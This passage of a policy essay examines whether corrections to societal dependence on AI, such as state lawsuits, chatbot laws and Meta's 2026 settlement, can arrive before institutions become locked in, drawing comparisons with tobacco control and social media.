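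The Pentagon ended its dependence on Claude but not on Palantir. Claude was a component of Maven, a platform that Palantir owns and the military only licenses. Palantir could replace Claude because Maven lets users choose among several models, and Sankar said this freedom to switch was driving his company's commercial growth. Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon relies more deeply on the companies that hold its data and run its systems, after decades of giving up its own ability to build and maintain those systems. To reverse that, they say, the government would have to accept higher costs and some inefficiency while it rebuilt its expertise. Replacing Claude involved much less expense and inefficiency because Palantir and its software stayed in place.

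A small part of the phase-out did involve working without AI. In March an official said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching datasets with Microsoft Excel. This suggests that they still knew how, which is mildly encouraging. But Anthropic had won its contract only about seven months before the order, so few offices would have had time to lose skilled staff or forget their old methods. If an AI system becomes harder to withdraw the longer it is used, the Pentagon's withdrawal was close to the easiest case.

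### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and released Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government barred foreigners from accessing either model because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't immediately check users' nationality. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and called the order a misunderstanding.

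The suspension ended for most users on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new filter and the government lifted its controls. Some American organisations had access to Mythos 5 again from 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Users of Fable 5 could go back to Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect, or switch to a rival such as GPT-5.5. Anthropic apologised for the disruption. How many customers left is unclear. On 12 July, after the suspension, the programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI was gaining users, but he attributed this to uncertainty about whether Anthropic would keep Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions (Willison, 2026).

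Losing Mythos 5 may have mattered more to the few who had it, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding flaws in software. More than 100 cybersecurity experts called on the government to reverse the order (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). Their protest shows that they valued the models but is little evidence that they depended on them, since three days is too short to lose a skill or dismiss a colleague.

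The episode is more interesting as an example of a government restricting several suppliers at once. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. A user who wanted the best models could therefore have found more than one unavailable. But each action applied only to the newest models, so users lost only a recent improvement. Older AI systems could do most of the same work, and nobody had to return to doing it by hand.

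### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The best measurements of how losing an AI tool affects people's output come from Italy, though they are old. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using records from GitHub, where developers store and share code.

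Their first paper, published in 2023 and based on more than 8,000 users, found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. The ban also increased the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT, and some from people remembering how to work without it.

A second paper in 2024, based on records of more than 36,000 people, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban may have spared beginners from struggling with bad suggestions. Because the two papers' results differ, it is unwise to quote the 50% fall alone as the effect of losing AI.

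ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy suspended it. Programmers had learned their trade without it, and GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, remained available. The same ban today would interrupt far more work, because AI now writes a large share of many companies' code and some programmers have never worked without it. The Italian results are most useful as a warning about study length, since a two-day experiment would have found a large loss where a month-long one might have found almost none.

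### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people found warm and encouraging, with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users protested that the change had broken their working routines, and others grieved for a companion. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did so.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice and despite new protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

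Switching products, the usual remedy for dependence on a vendor, did not work for people attached to GPT-4o. They wanted that model in particular, so neither OpenAI's newer and more capable GPT-5 nor a rival's product was a substitute. Such people may not be dependent on AI in general. After the loss, some might find another chatbot, while others might turn to friends or feel better in time. Following a few hundred of them for a year would show how often each happened and give a first estimate of how hard attachment is to reverse.

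The two removals also suggest that whether a withdrawal lasts depends on the company's willingness to bear the consequences. In 2025 OpenAI restored the model almost at once, because complaints from paying customers were expensive and bringing it back was easy. Six months later it let the second removal stand despite complaints. Individual users may have been just as distressed the second time, but by then fewer people were choosing the model.

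### A test of working without AI

A more informative test would remove every AI system from a whole function for several months. The housing office, for example, could stop using AI to sort and answer letters for half a year. It would also have to switch off the AI features in its email and translation software, and check that clerks were not using chatbots on their own phones, as some Italians probably did on their computers. It would record how many letters it answered each week, how many answers were wrong and how large the backlog grew, and compare these figures with those from the months before.

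The office could then spend whatever it took to restore the old standard of service, by hiring clerks, paying overtime or retraining staff. Its reversal cost would be that spending plus the output it lost in the meantime. If the office couldn't get enough competent clerks within the six months at any price, that would also be important to know.

Several months are necessary because a short outage can make staff look more or less dependent on AI than they are. In the first week, they may do badly only because the change surprised them, or do well because they postpone difficult letters or rely on a few older colleagues who remember the previous system and cannot keep up the extra work for long.

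A single test would measure the cost of restoring the service at only one time. Repeating it every few years would show whether that cost was rising and how fast, information that forecasts of lock-in lack. If restoring the service took 5% of the office's annual budget in 2027 and 40% in 2033, the office would have good reason to worry about 2040. If the figure stayed at 5%, the office could keep using AI with much less concern.

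The test would be expensive, and dangerous in some functions. A hospital could not reasonably let patients wait for months to find out how well it reads scans without AI. It could run the test in one department and send urgent cases to others, but the AI in those departments would then substitute for the AI it had withdrawn, so the hospital would look less dependent than it was.

No organisation appears to have published a test like this for a function it had reorganised around AI. The Norwegian clinics that removed AI from colonoscopy came closest, but their doctors had kept doing the examinations themselves, so the clinics never had to find people who could replace the AI.

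## Whether the response to AI is moving faster than the response to tobacco

The response to chatbots is moving much faster than the response to tobacco. A US state sued OpenAI less than four years after it launched ChatGPT, whereas the states began suing cigarette makers only in 1994, 44 years after Doll and Hill's paper. But nearly all the new suits and laws are meant to protect children or people in crisis. A few rules limit what institutions may hand over to AI, but none seems to be aimed at loss of skill. Nobody has yet shown that any measure makes people less dependent.

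### How long social media took

Social media is a useful middle case because it is newer than cigarettes and older than chatbots, and scientists still argue about how much harm it does. Facebook opened in 2004 and Instagram in 2010, but good experiments came much later. In autumn 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to stay off Facebook for four weeks. In results published in 2020, the group was slightly happier than people who had carried on as usual, and still used Facebook less for some weeks after the payments stopped. Because the effect was small and the participants were adults, this was much weaker evidence about teenagers than Doll and Hill had about smokers.

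In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the *Wall Street Journal* thousands of pages of internal documents. In one, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. On 24 October 2023, a large group of states sued the company, by then called Meta, accusing it of designing its products to addict children and hiding the risks. Their case relied heavily on Meta's internal research, according to the privacy group EPIC. Internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson also leaked, but not until 1994, when cigarettes had been spreading for more than ninety years.

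| Step | Cigarettes | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product begins to spread | about 1900 | 2004 | 2022 |
| Good causal evidence of some harm | 1950 | about 2020 | about 2025, for learning only |
| Main suits by US states begin | 1994 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Settlement with most states | 1998 | 2026 | none yet |

Most of the time saved came before anyone went to court. The states took about four and a half years to go from their first tobacco suit to the Master Settlement Agreement, and nearly three to settle with Meta. The gap between causal evidence and the first big suits shrank much more, from 44 years to about three. One likely reason is that lawyers and attorneys general had already seen the strategy work against tobacco. Another is that people who blame Instagram or a chatbot for their distress usually do so within months or years, while a smoker's cancer took decades to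 appear.

The states also acted before the science was settled. At a trial in early 2026, Meta and YouTube were still arguing that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. If the companies are right, the states have moved quickly against a harm smaller than they think.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The agreement covers 48 states, Washington, D.C., and some US territories, and will cost the company up to $18 billion over ten years, according to The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day. The main group of states will get between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, and Texas will get more than $1 billion on top, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves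 Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Like the tobacco companies in 1998, Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Meta will pay the last $5 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and also contribute money. According to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, each of those companies would pay about $5.3 billion, but according to the Free Speech Center's report, the two would split that amount. The judge doubted that this part of the settlement would ever take effect, because neither company was a party to the case. The lawyers answered that various states were already suing those companies or seeking laws with similar requirements, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal reports.

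The terms for teenagers are specific.

- They get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, with automatic pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use.
- By default, the apps lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. and send no push notifications during school hours.
- Meta must hide the number of likes on posts, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and check ages more strictly.
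- An independent auditor will report to the states on how Meta carries all this out.

Only a parent can loosen the time limits. Messaging and watching long videos do not count towards the two hours, so a teenager could stay on the apps much longer without breaking the rules. Gonzalez Rogers also asked what would happen to teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise their accounts. She approved the deal anyway, saying she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak".

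Florida and New Mexico are not part of the settlement. New Mexico had taken Meta to trial on its own and won a judgment that EPIC puts at nearly $1 billion. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, thought the deal was too soft and called the payouts "peanuts". Spread over ten years, $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The four states at trial had sought about $200 billion. Meta's share price rose slightly on the day it settled.

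The time limits will last five years, or ten if the rivals join. Most of Meta's duties begin only around late February 2027, about six months after the settlement took effect on 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Calvert, who writes for a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls the whole arrangement a ten-year experiment. He also reports the complaint that some of the design changes would be unconstitutional if a legislature imposed them. If so, American states may be able to get such changes only through settlements, which companies must agree to.

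*Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), from the consumer group Center for Digital Democracy, makes the opposite complaint, that the states asked for too little. It points out that Meta still earns nearly all its money by selling its users' attention to advertisers, so the company still has a reason to keep that attention. Tobacco companies also kept selling cigarettes after 1998, but higher prices and indoor smoking bans then worked against them, whereas the Meta deal does not make Instagram more expensive to use.

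Meta also faces claims from individuals and school districts, which the states had no power to settle. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Some 1,200 school districts were still suing in May, Fortune (2026) reports. If juries keep awarding damages, these cases might change the companies' behaviour more than the settlement does, because their cost has no agreed limit.

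### Faster again with chatbots

OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, nearly four years after it launched ChatGPT. Meta introduced them for Instagram in 2024, fourteen years after the app launched and twelve years after Meta bought it. The ChatGPT accounts bar romantic conversations and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user, according to ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026). The article suggests that AI companies moved faster because they had watched the public turn against social media.

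The comparison comes out much the same if it starts when each product had about 500 million regular users instead of at launch. Instagram reached that size in 2016 and ChatGPT in early 2025, and teenagers then waited eight more years on Instagram and less than two on ChatGPT. Counting only from launch could make OpenAI look better than it should, because ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram and so reached more teenagers in each year after launch.

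Lawsuits have moved quickly too. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son grew attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. By June more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI, according to Stan. By 1 December a court in San Francisco was handling 33 such suits together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). These cases remain open, so the families suing over deaths don't yet know whether the courts will hold OpenAI responsible.

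Stan reports that courts have refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Social media companies relied on this defence for years, and it delayed many suits against them. Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to it because their own products write the words. If higher courts agree with these rulings, chatbot makers will lose the defence.

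On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It argues that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A dispute over which court should hear the case took up part of the summer, until a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without safeguards set by a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

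On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share the same lawyers, that long passages of their complaints are identical, and that many of the claims echo those against Meta. Reusing a complaint is much quicker than writing a new one. A settlement would come in 2029 if it took as long as the states' settlement with Meta, or at the end of 2030 if the suits moved at the pace of the tobacco suits.

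Those dates depend on the states having a comparable case, and they may not. The plaintiff in a suit over a suicide has to connect one person's conversations with that person's death, and no study yet shows how often chatbots cause such harm in the population. On the other hand, the conversations survive as evidence, while there was no comparable record of what cigarettes had done to a smoker in 1955.

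### What the chatbot laws require

State legislators had taken up nearly 100 bills on chatbots by August 2026. California passed one of the first such laws, Senate Bill 243, in 2025. It applies to "companion chatbots", AI systems that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. A company that offers one must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. If the company knows some users are minors, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

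This law would do almost nothing for the widower who talks to an AI companion every evening, because he is an adult, isn't suicidal, and knows he is talking to a machine. An earlier version of the bill would have helped him somewhat by stopping companies from using unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do, to keep people engaged. Legislators removed that clause before they passed the bill.

The law also exempts chatbots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, research or technical help. The exemption makes sense in a law about companions, but it leaves out the uses most likely to cause deskilling and institutional reliance.

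China has addressed dependence much more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and engages people emotionally. Under the draft, companies may not design their products with the goal of replacing users' social contacts or getting users addicted. They must assess how dependent users have become and step in when someone shows signs of addiction. The chatbot must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services may not make it hard to end a conversation.

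These provisions protect adults as well as children, so they would cover the widower. But to judge how dependent he is, the company would have to analyse his most private conversations, and a Chinese company may have to share what it learns with the state. The draft is less clear about how much dependence is too much, a question that researchers also struggle with when they study emotional reliance.

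### Rules about work and skill

Rules that would limit institutional reliance are much harder to find, though a few come close. Since 2025, Illinois has barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in their place, but it allows them to use AI for paperwork. In California, only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary, so a health insurer cannot leave that decision to software. Legislators wrote both rules to protect patients, but the rules also keep trained people in jobs that AI might otherwise have taken over.

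The law may do little to preserve doctors' skills as a side effect. An insurer could technically comply by employing one doctor to approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day, and that doctor might still lose the ability to judge a case alone. The European Union's AI Act has a similar limit. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions the danger that people will trust the machine too readily, but it does not require an organisation to show that its staff could do the job themselves.

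European financial law comes closest to dealing with an institution's ability to stop using a system. Since January 2025, banks and insurers in the EU have had to plan how they would stop relying on an outside technology supplier that supports an important function, either by moving to another supplier or by bringing the work back in-house. A bank can therefore comply by planning to replace one company's model with another's, so the rule deals well with dependence on a vendor but does not reduce dependence on AI itself.

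The housing office could obey all these rules and still stop employing clerks. Other rules, in aviation or medicine for example, may make professionals practise without automation. But no law appears to require such practice because of AI, and none of the state suits against OpenAI seems to be about lost skill.

This isn't surprising, because few people will campaign or sue over lost skill as they did over tobacco and social media. Parents whose child has died will campaign for years. A student who never learned to write well may not notice, and a clerk whom the housing office never hired has no reason to suspect AI. Lawsuits also need a plaintiff whose loss a court can measure. The states sued the tobacco companies partly to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. It is hard to think of a similar bill for offices that can no longer work without AI, since the harm would appear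 only when the AI failed.

Employers and customers benefit immediately from delegation to AI, so the tobacco record may be too optimistic a guide to institutional reliance on it. By 1964 no significant group outside the tobacco industry wanted more smoking at work, whereas most organisations that use AI have good reasons to want more of it.

### Whether anything has reduced dependence

Laws and settlements come early in a correction cycle, and no published evidence yet shows that any of the measures above has reduced dependence on chatbots. Most are too new for such evidence to exist. OpenAI introduced its teen accounts in August, and Meta's time limits have not yet taken effect.

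Experience with video games suggests that time limits can fail. In 2019 China restricted players under 18 to 90 minutes on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed billions of hours of play in a paper published in 2023 and found no sign that heavy gaming had become less common after the restriction. Their data did not include players' ages, so they could have missed a fall among children, and the government imposed much stricter limits in 2021. Still, the 2019 limit had looked strong when it was announced, and children could get round it by borrowing an adult's account. Teenagers might get round limits on Instagram or ChatGPT in the same way.

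Time limits may also work poorly for chatbots. Experts told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that the protections in the Meta settlement would not transfer easily to AI because young people use it differently. An hour of scrolling is much the same for everyone, but a student could spend an hour with ChatGPT learning fractions or having it write three essays. A time limit would treat both uses the same, and the ban on romantic conversations would not apply to either.

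Character.AI has taken the boldest measure so far. In November 2025, about three years after its product launched and with the lawsuits pending, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. These were the users people worried about most, and no cigarette company ever did anything similar. What the teenagers did next matters more than the ban itself, since some may have moved to a rival with fewer rules. A survey of former users could have shown how many did.

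It may be harder to find out whether measures work for chatbots than it was for social media. Belli, who co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, explains why in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). Outsiders can learn something about a social network by collecting public posts, but only the user and the company see a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to ask users to donate their chats or rely on the company's cooperation, which it can withdraw. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many outsiders used to follow what spread on its platforms.

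Dependence on AI is harder to measure by survey than smoking. People can say whether they smoke, but they are poor judges of questions such as whether they could do their jobs without AI.

The order of events also differs. Americans had been smoking less for decades when the cigarette companies settled, but AI lawsuits and laws have arrived while use is still growing quickly. That is encouraging if early rules can keep dependence from forming. It also makes legal milestones a weaker measure of progress, since a settlement with OpenAI in 2029 might come before any decline has begun.

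### How the industry resists

AI companies and their investors are spending heavily to shape the rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for advanced AI. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Tobacco companies rarely split in this way, and a divided industry should find it harder to delay rules, at least those that some of its members would accept.

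The industry has also sought federal help to override state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order said the proposed law should not override state protections for children, but states that wanted to limit how far insurers or housing offices delegate to AI could expect no such exception. The politics therefore favours the same narrow set of protections as the lawsuits do.

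Critics disagree about whether AI companies are following the tobacco industry's strategy. Guest thinks they are, citing the money they give to researchers. Kayser-Bril (2026) disagrees in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by demanding more research, while AI executives talk about the possibility that their products could end civilisation. In his view, this draws attention away from harms that people can already document, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

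His main evidence is about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and had mostly discussed present harms. By September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was warning of extinction and praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the act.

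This shows that the talk of catastrophe was convenient for the companies, but not that they started it for that reason, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely. Scientists with no product to sell had been warning about advanced AI for years, and many of them signed the 2023 letter. Warnings of extinction are also a risky way to avoid regulation, since they could lead governments to impose far stricter rules than a law on deepfakes. Any distraction was temporary, since the lawsuits and chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 are almost entirely about harms that people say have already happened.

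Companies can use both strategies, depending on the audience. Kayser-Bril notes that Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence against social media was too weak, as cigarette makers would have done. Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, also make AI. OpenAI talks publicly about catastrophic risks, but when the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death, it denied in court that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed his "misuse" of the product. Most companies would defend themselves in such a case, so the denial is little evidence of how honest they are. But it does suggest that arguments over cause, which took up so much of tobacco's fifty years, will return as soon as AI companies face large damages.

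The industry has hardly needed either strategy when it comes to lost skill, because the evidence is recent and partly conflicting and few people are demanding rules. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic or with ties to it. Unlike the cigarette companies, which kept their own findings secret for decades, Anthropic published its findings, but so far no government has acted on them.

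## Which comes first, lock-in or correction

Nobody yet knows whether lock-in or correction will come first, and the answer probably differs between institutions such as schools and armies. A correction at tobacco's pace would leave most of this century for lock-in to happen first, while one four times as fast would leave until the early 2040s. Surveys suggest that most American employers could still manage without AI.

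### The timing condition

The argument from tobacco holds only if lock-in (year L) comes before society completes its correction (year C). Both dates must refer to the same function and the same kind of dependence.

The two dates also affect each other. Suppose a law passed in 2030 made the housing office keep five clerks who could answer letters without AI. The correction would be far from complete, but lock-in might move from 2035 to 2060, or never happen. A correction can therefore come in time without being complete, if it stops dependence from growing soon enough. Smoking took 13 years to stop growing. Dependence can also delay the correction, because an office that cannot work without AI has a strong reason to oppose rules that would make it try.

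Schoolwork may be the easiest function to correct. A school can set exams without AI next term, and a new class arrives every year, so one badly taught year group doesn't stop teachers from doing better with the next. The evidence of harm from AI is also best for schoolwork. In programming, companies adopt AI quickly, and the forecast shortage of senior staff would begin in 2030. Training a medical specialist takes a decade or more, so medicine could lose a great deal by neglecting one generation. But it has licensing bodies that could require practice without AI, and hospitals that already measure how well some doctors perform.

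Public administration has little of this, so the evidence that would start a correction may never appear. The argument looks strongest in defence, where commanders fear falling behind a rival and much of the evidence would be secret.

### What tobacco's pace would mean for AI

The dates below are an illustration, not a forecast, and assume that AI would go through tobacco's stages in the same proportions. For tobacco, the official finding came 14 years after the 1950 studies, the national settlement came after 48 years, and smoking prevalence dropped below 10% after 74 years. Half-years are rounded down.

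| Clock starts | Pace | Official finding | National settlement | Large fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tobacco's | 2036 | 2070 | 2096 |
| 2022 | Four times tobacco's | 2025 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 2025 | Tobacco's | 2039 | 2073 | 2099 |
| 2025 | Four times tobacco's | 2028 | 2037 | 2043 |
| 2030 | Tobacco's | 2044 | 2078 | 2104 |
| 2030 | Four times tobacco's | 2033 | 2042 | 2048 |

The 2025 start suits learning, because good experiments appeared at about that time. Starting in 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, would make AI's correction look further along than it is, because it compares a product's launch with the discovery that smoking was deadly. The 2030 start assumes that good evidence of harm has not yet appeared, which is the right assumption for attachment and institutional reliance, but the year itself is a guess. If nobody ever produces such evidence, there will be no C.

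The pace of correction matters much more than when it starts. Quadrupling the pace brings the settlement forward by 36 years, while the three starting dates differ by at most eight. But a late start adds proportionally more to the total when correction is faster. At four times tobacco's pace, the settlement comes 12 years after the evidence, so waiting eight more years for the evidence adds two thirds to the total.

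Tobacco control took 48 years to reach a national settlement. To get that far by an assumed lock-in date, the correction for AI dependence would have to move 48/N times as fast, where N is the number of years available.

| Clock starts | Settlement by 2030 | Settlement by 2035 | Settlement by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 times | 3.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 2025 | 9.6 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
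| 2030 | Impossible | 9.6 times | 3.2 times |

Social media took about six years to get from good experiments to Meta's settlement with the states, or eight times tobacco's pace. If the same process for AI started in 2025, it would finish in about 2031, which is before lock-in in 2035 but after lock-in in 2030.

However, a settlement does not mean that dependence has fallen, and there is no reason to expect every stage to speed up equally. Lawyers can reuse an old complaint, but an office that needs experienced clerks has to wait for them to gain experience.

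### Decades or a few years

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that there is plenty of time. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption by people and firms. Each can happen only so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects on society to take decades.

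They still hold this view. On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than progress in AI will. They think slowing things down can buy "valuable time", though they object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that the framework might stop applying in one case, if AI began to improve itself without much human help. Even then, he expects no single laboratory achievement to put everyone suddenly out of work.

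Lambert (2026) stresses the slowness of AI's impact more strongly in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* He calls AI a "rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century.

Even if AI takes decades to settle into institutions, a correction at tobacco's pace could come too late, because tobacco's took decades too. If AI needed thirty years from 2025, it would finish in 2055, 18 years before a settlement at tobacco's pace. The inertia that Kapoor and colleagues describe would also slow the correction. A housing office that takes ten years to adopt AI may take as long to rebuild its staff, and legislatures are no quicker than housing offices. So their view implies a later lock-in, but not that correction would come first. If lock-in is that slow, though, a modest improvement on tobacco's pace might be enough. The correction would have to run 1.6 times as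 fast as tobacco's to reach a settlement by 2055, and 2.5 times as fast to reach the large fall.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects major advances in AI in far less than thirty years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

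Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which tests AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They extend recent trends in several ways and get dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. The close agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on the same recent acceleration.

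The group has revised its forecasts quickly and in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the speed in the group's scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened only slightly. Even its most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group inferred three months later. It would be unwise to plan around 2027 as a fixed date, or to assume that the next revision will push it back.

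If Lifland and colleagues are right, a correction four times as fast as tobacco's would have produced only an official finding by 2028. So they ask for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would not have to wait for a correction cycle.

Economists and technologists mostly disagree on speed, with most economists siding with Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have incentives to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different assumptions. More evidence about AI may therefore not settle the disagreement soon.

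### Why capable AI may not bring lock-in quickly

Neither camp is forecasting lock-in. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Someone could accept the first two and doubt the third. Lock-in also requires that institutions have lost the means of going back or are unwilling to pay for it.

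The loss of skilled people depends on how fast careers end, and a better model does not make people age faster. Suppose that a superhuman model comes out in December 2027, and the housing office adopts it the next day and stops hiring clerks. If a tenth of the clerks leave each year, 59% will remain after five years and 35% after ten. Even if the office dismissed everyone at once, most of them would still be alive in 2030, though out of practice and working elsewhere. Rehiring them would cost money, but the office would not have to wait for a new generation.

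Capable AI can still raise the reversal cost straight away, because that cost includes lost output. If AI has sped up the planning of strikes as much as Palantir's technology chief says, giving it up would mean losing a lot of output long before any planner retired. AI as good as Lifland and colleagues expect would raise the reversal cost in this way almost everywhere.

This kind of lock-in happens quickly, but it is the kind that least obviously needs correcting, because people would be keeping AI mainly for its usefulness. It would be a concern only if AI did some harm that its users don't bear or don't notice, such as reducing voters' influence or the training that today's children will get. A very capable AI might also make it easier to stop relying on AI, if it could train new clerks faster than the old clerks could.

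### Trying AI and depending on it

In May 2026, 62% of American adults surveyed used generative AI at work or in their personal lives, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* That figure includes people who had used it only once. In the same month, 45.2% of employed adults used it for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier, but it took up only 6.3% of all working hours, according to the national survey described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a separate study involving Gallup, which found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly.

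Published estimates of the share of organisations using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine tenths, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that they measure different things. The consultancy McKinsey asked 1,719 people whether their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, and nearly nine in ten said yes. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp tracks the share of businesses in its data that paid for an AI product, which was 55.9% in September 2026.

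The US Census Bureau asks a much broader sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share answering yes rose from 17.3% to 24.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, and from 18.1% to 27.6% in health care and social assistance.

None of these figures measures dependence. A company that pays for a chatbot subscription and a company that has dismissed its whole legal department both count as one adopter. Better signs of how close firms are to lock-in are how much of their work they have handed over to AI and whether they have let people go.

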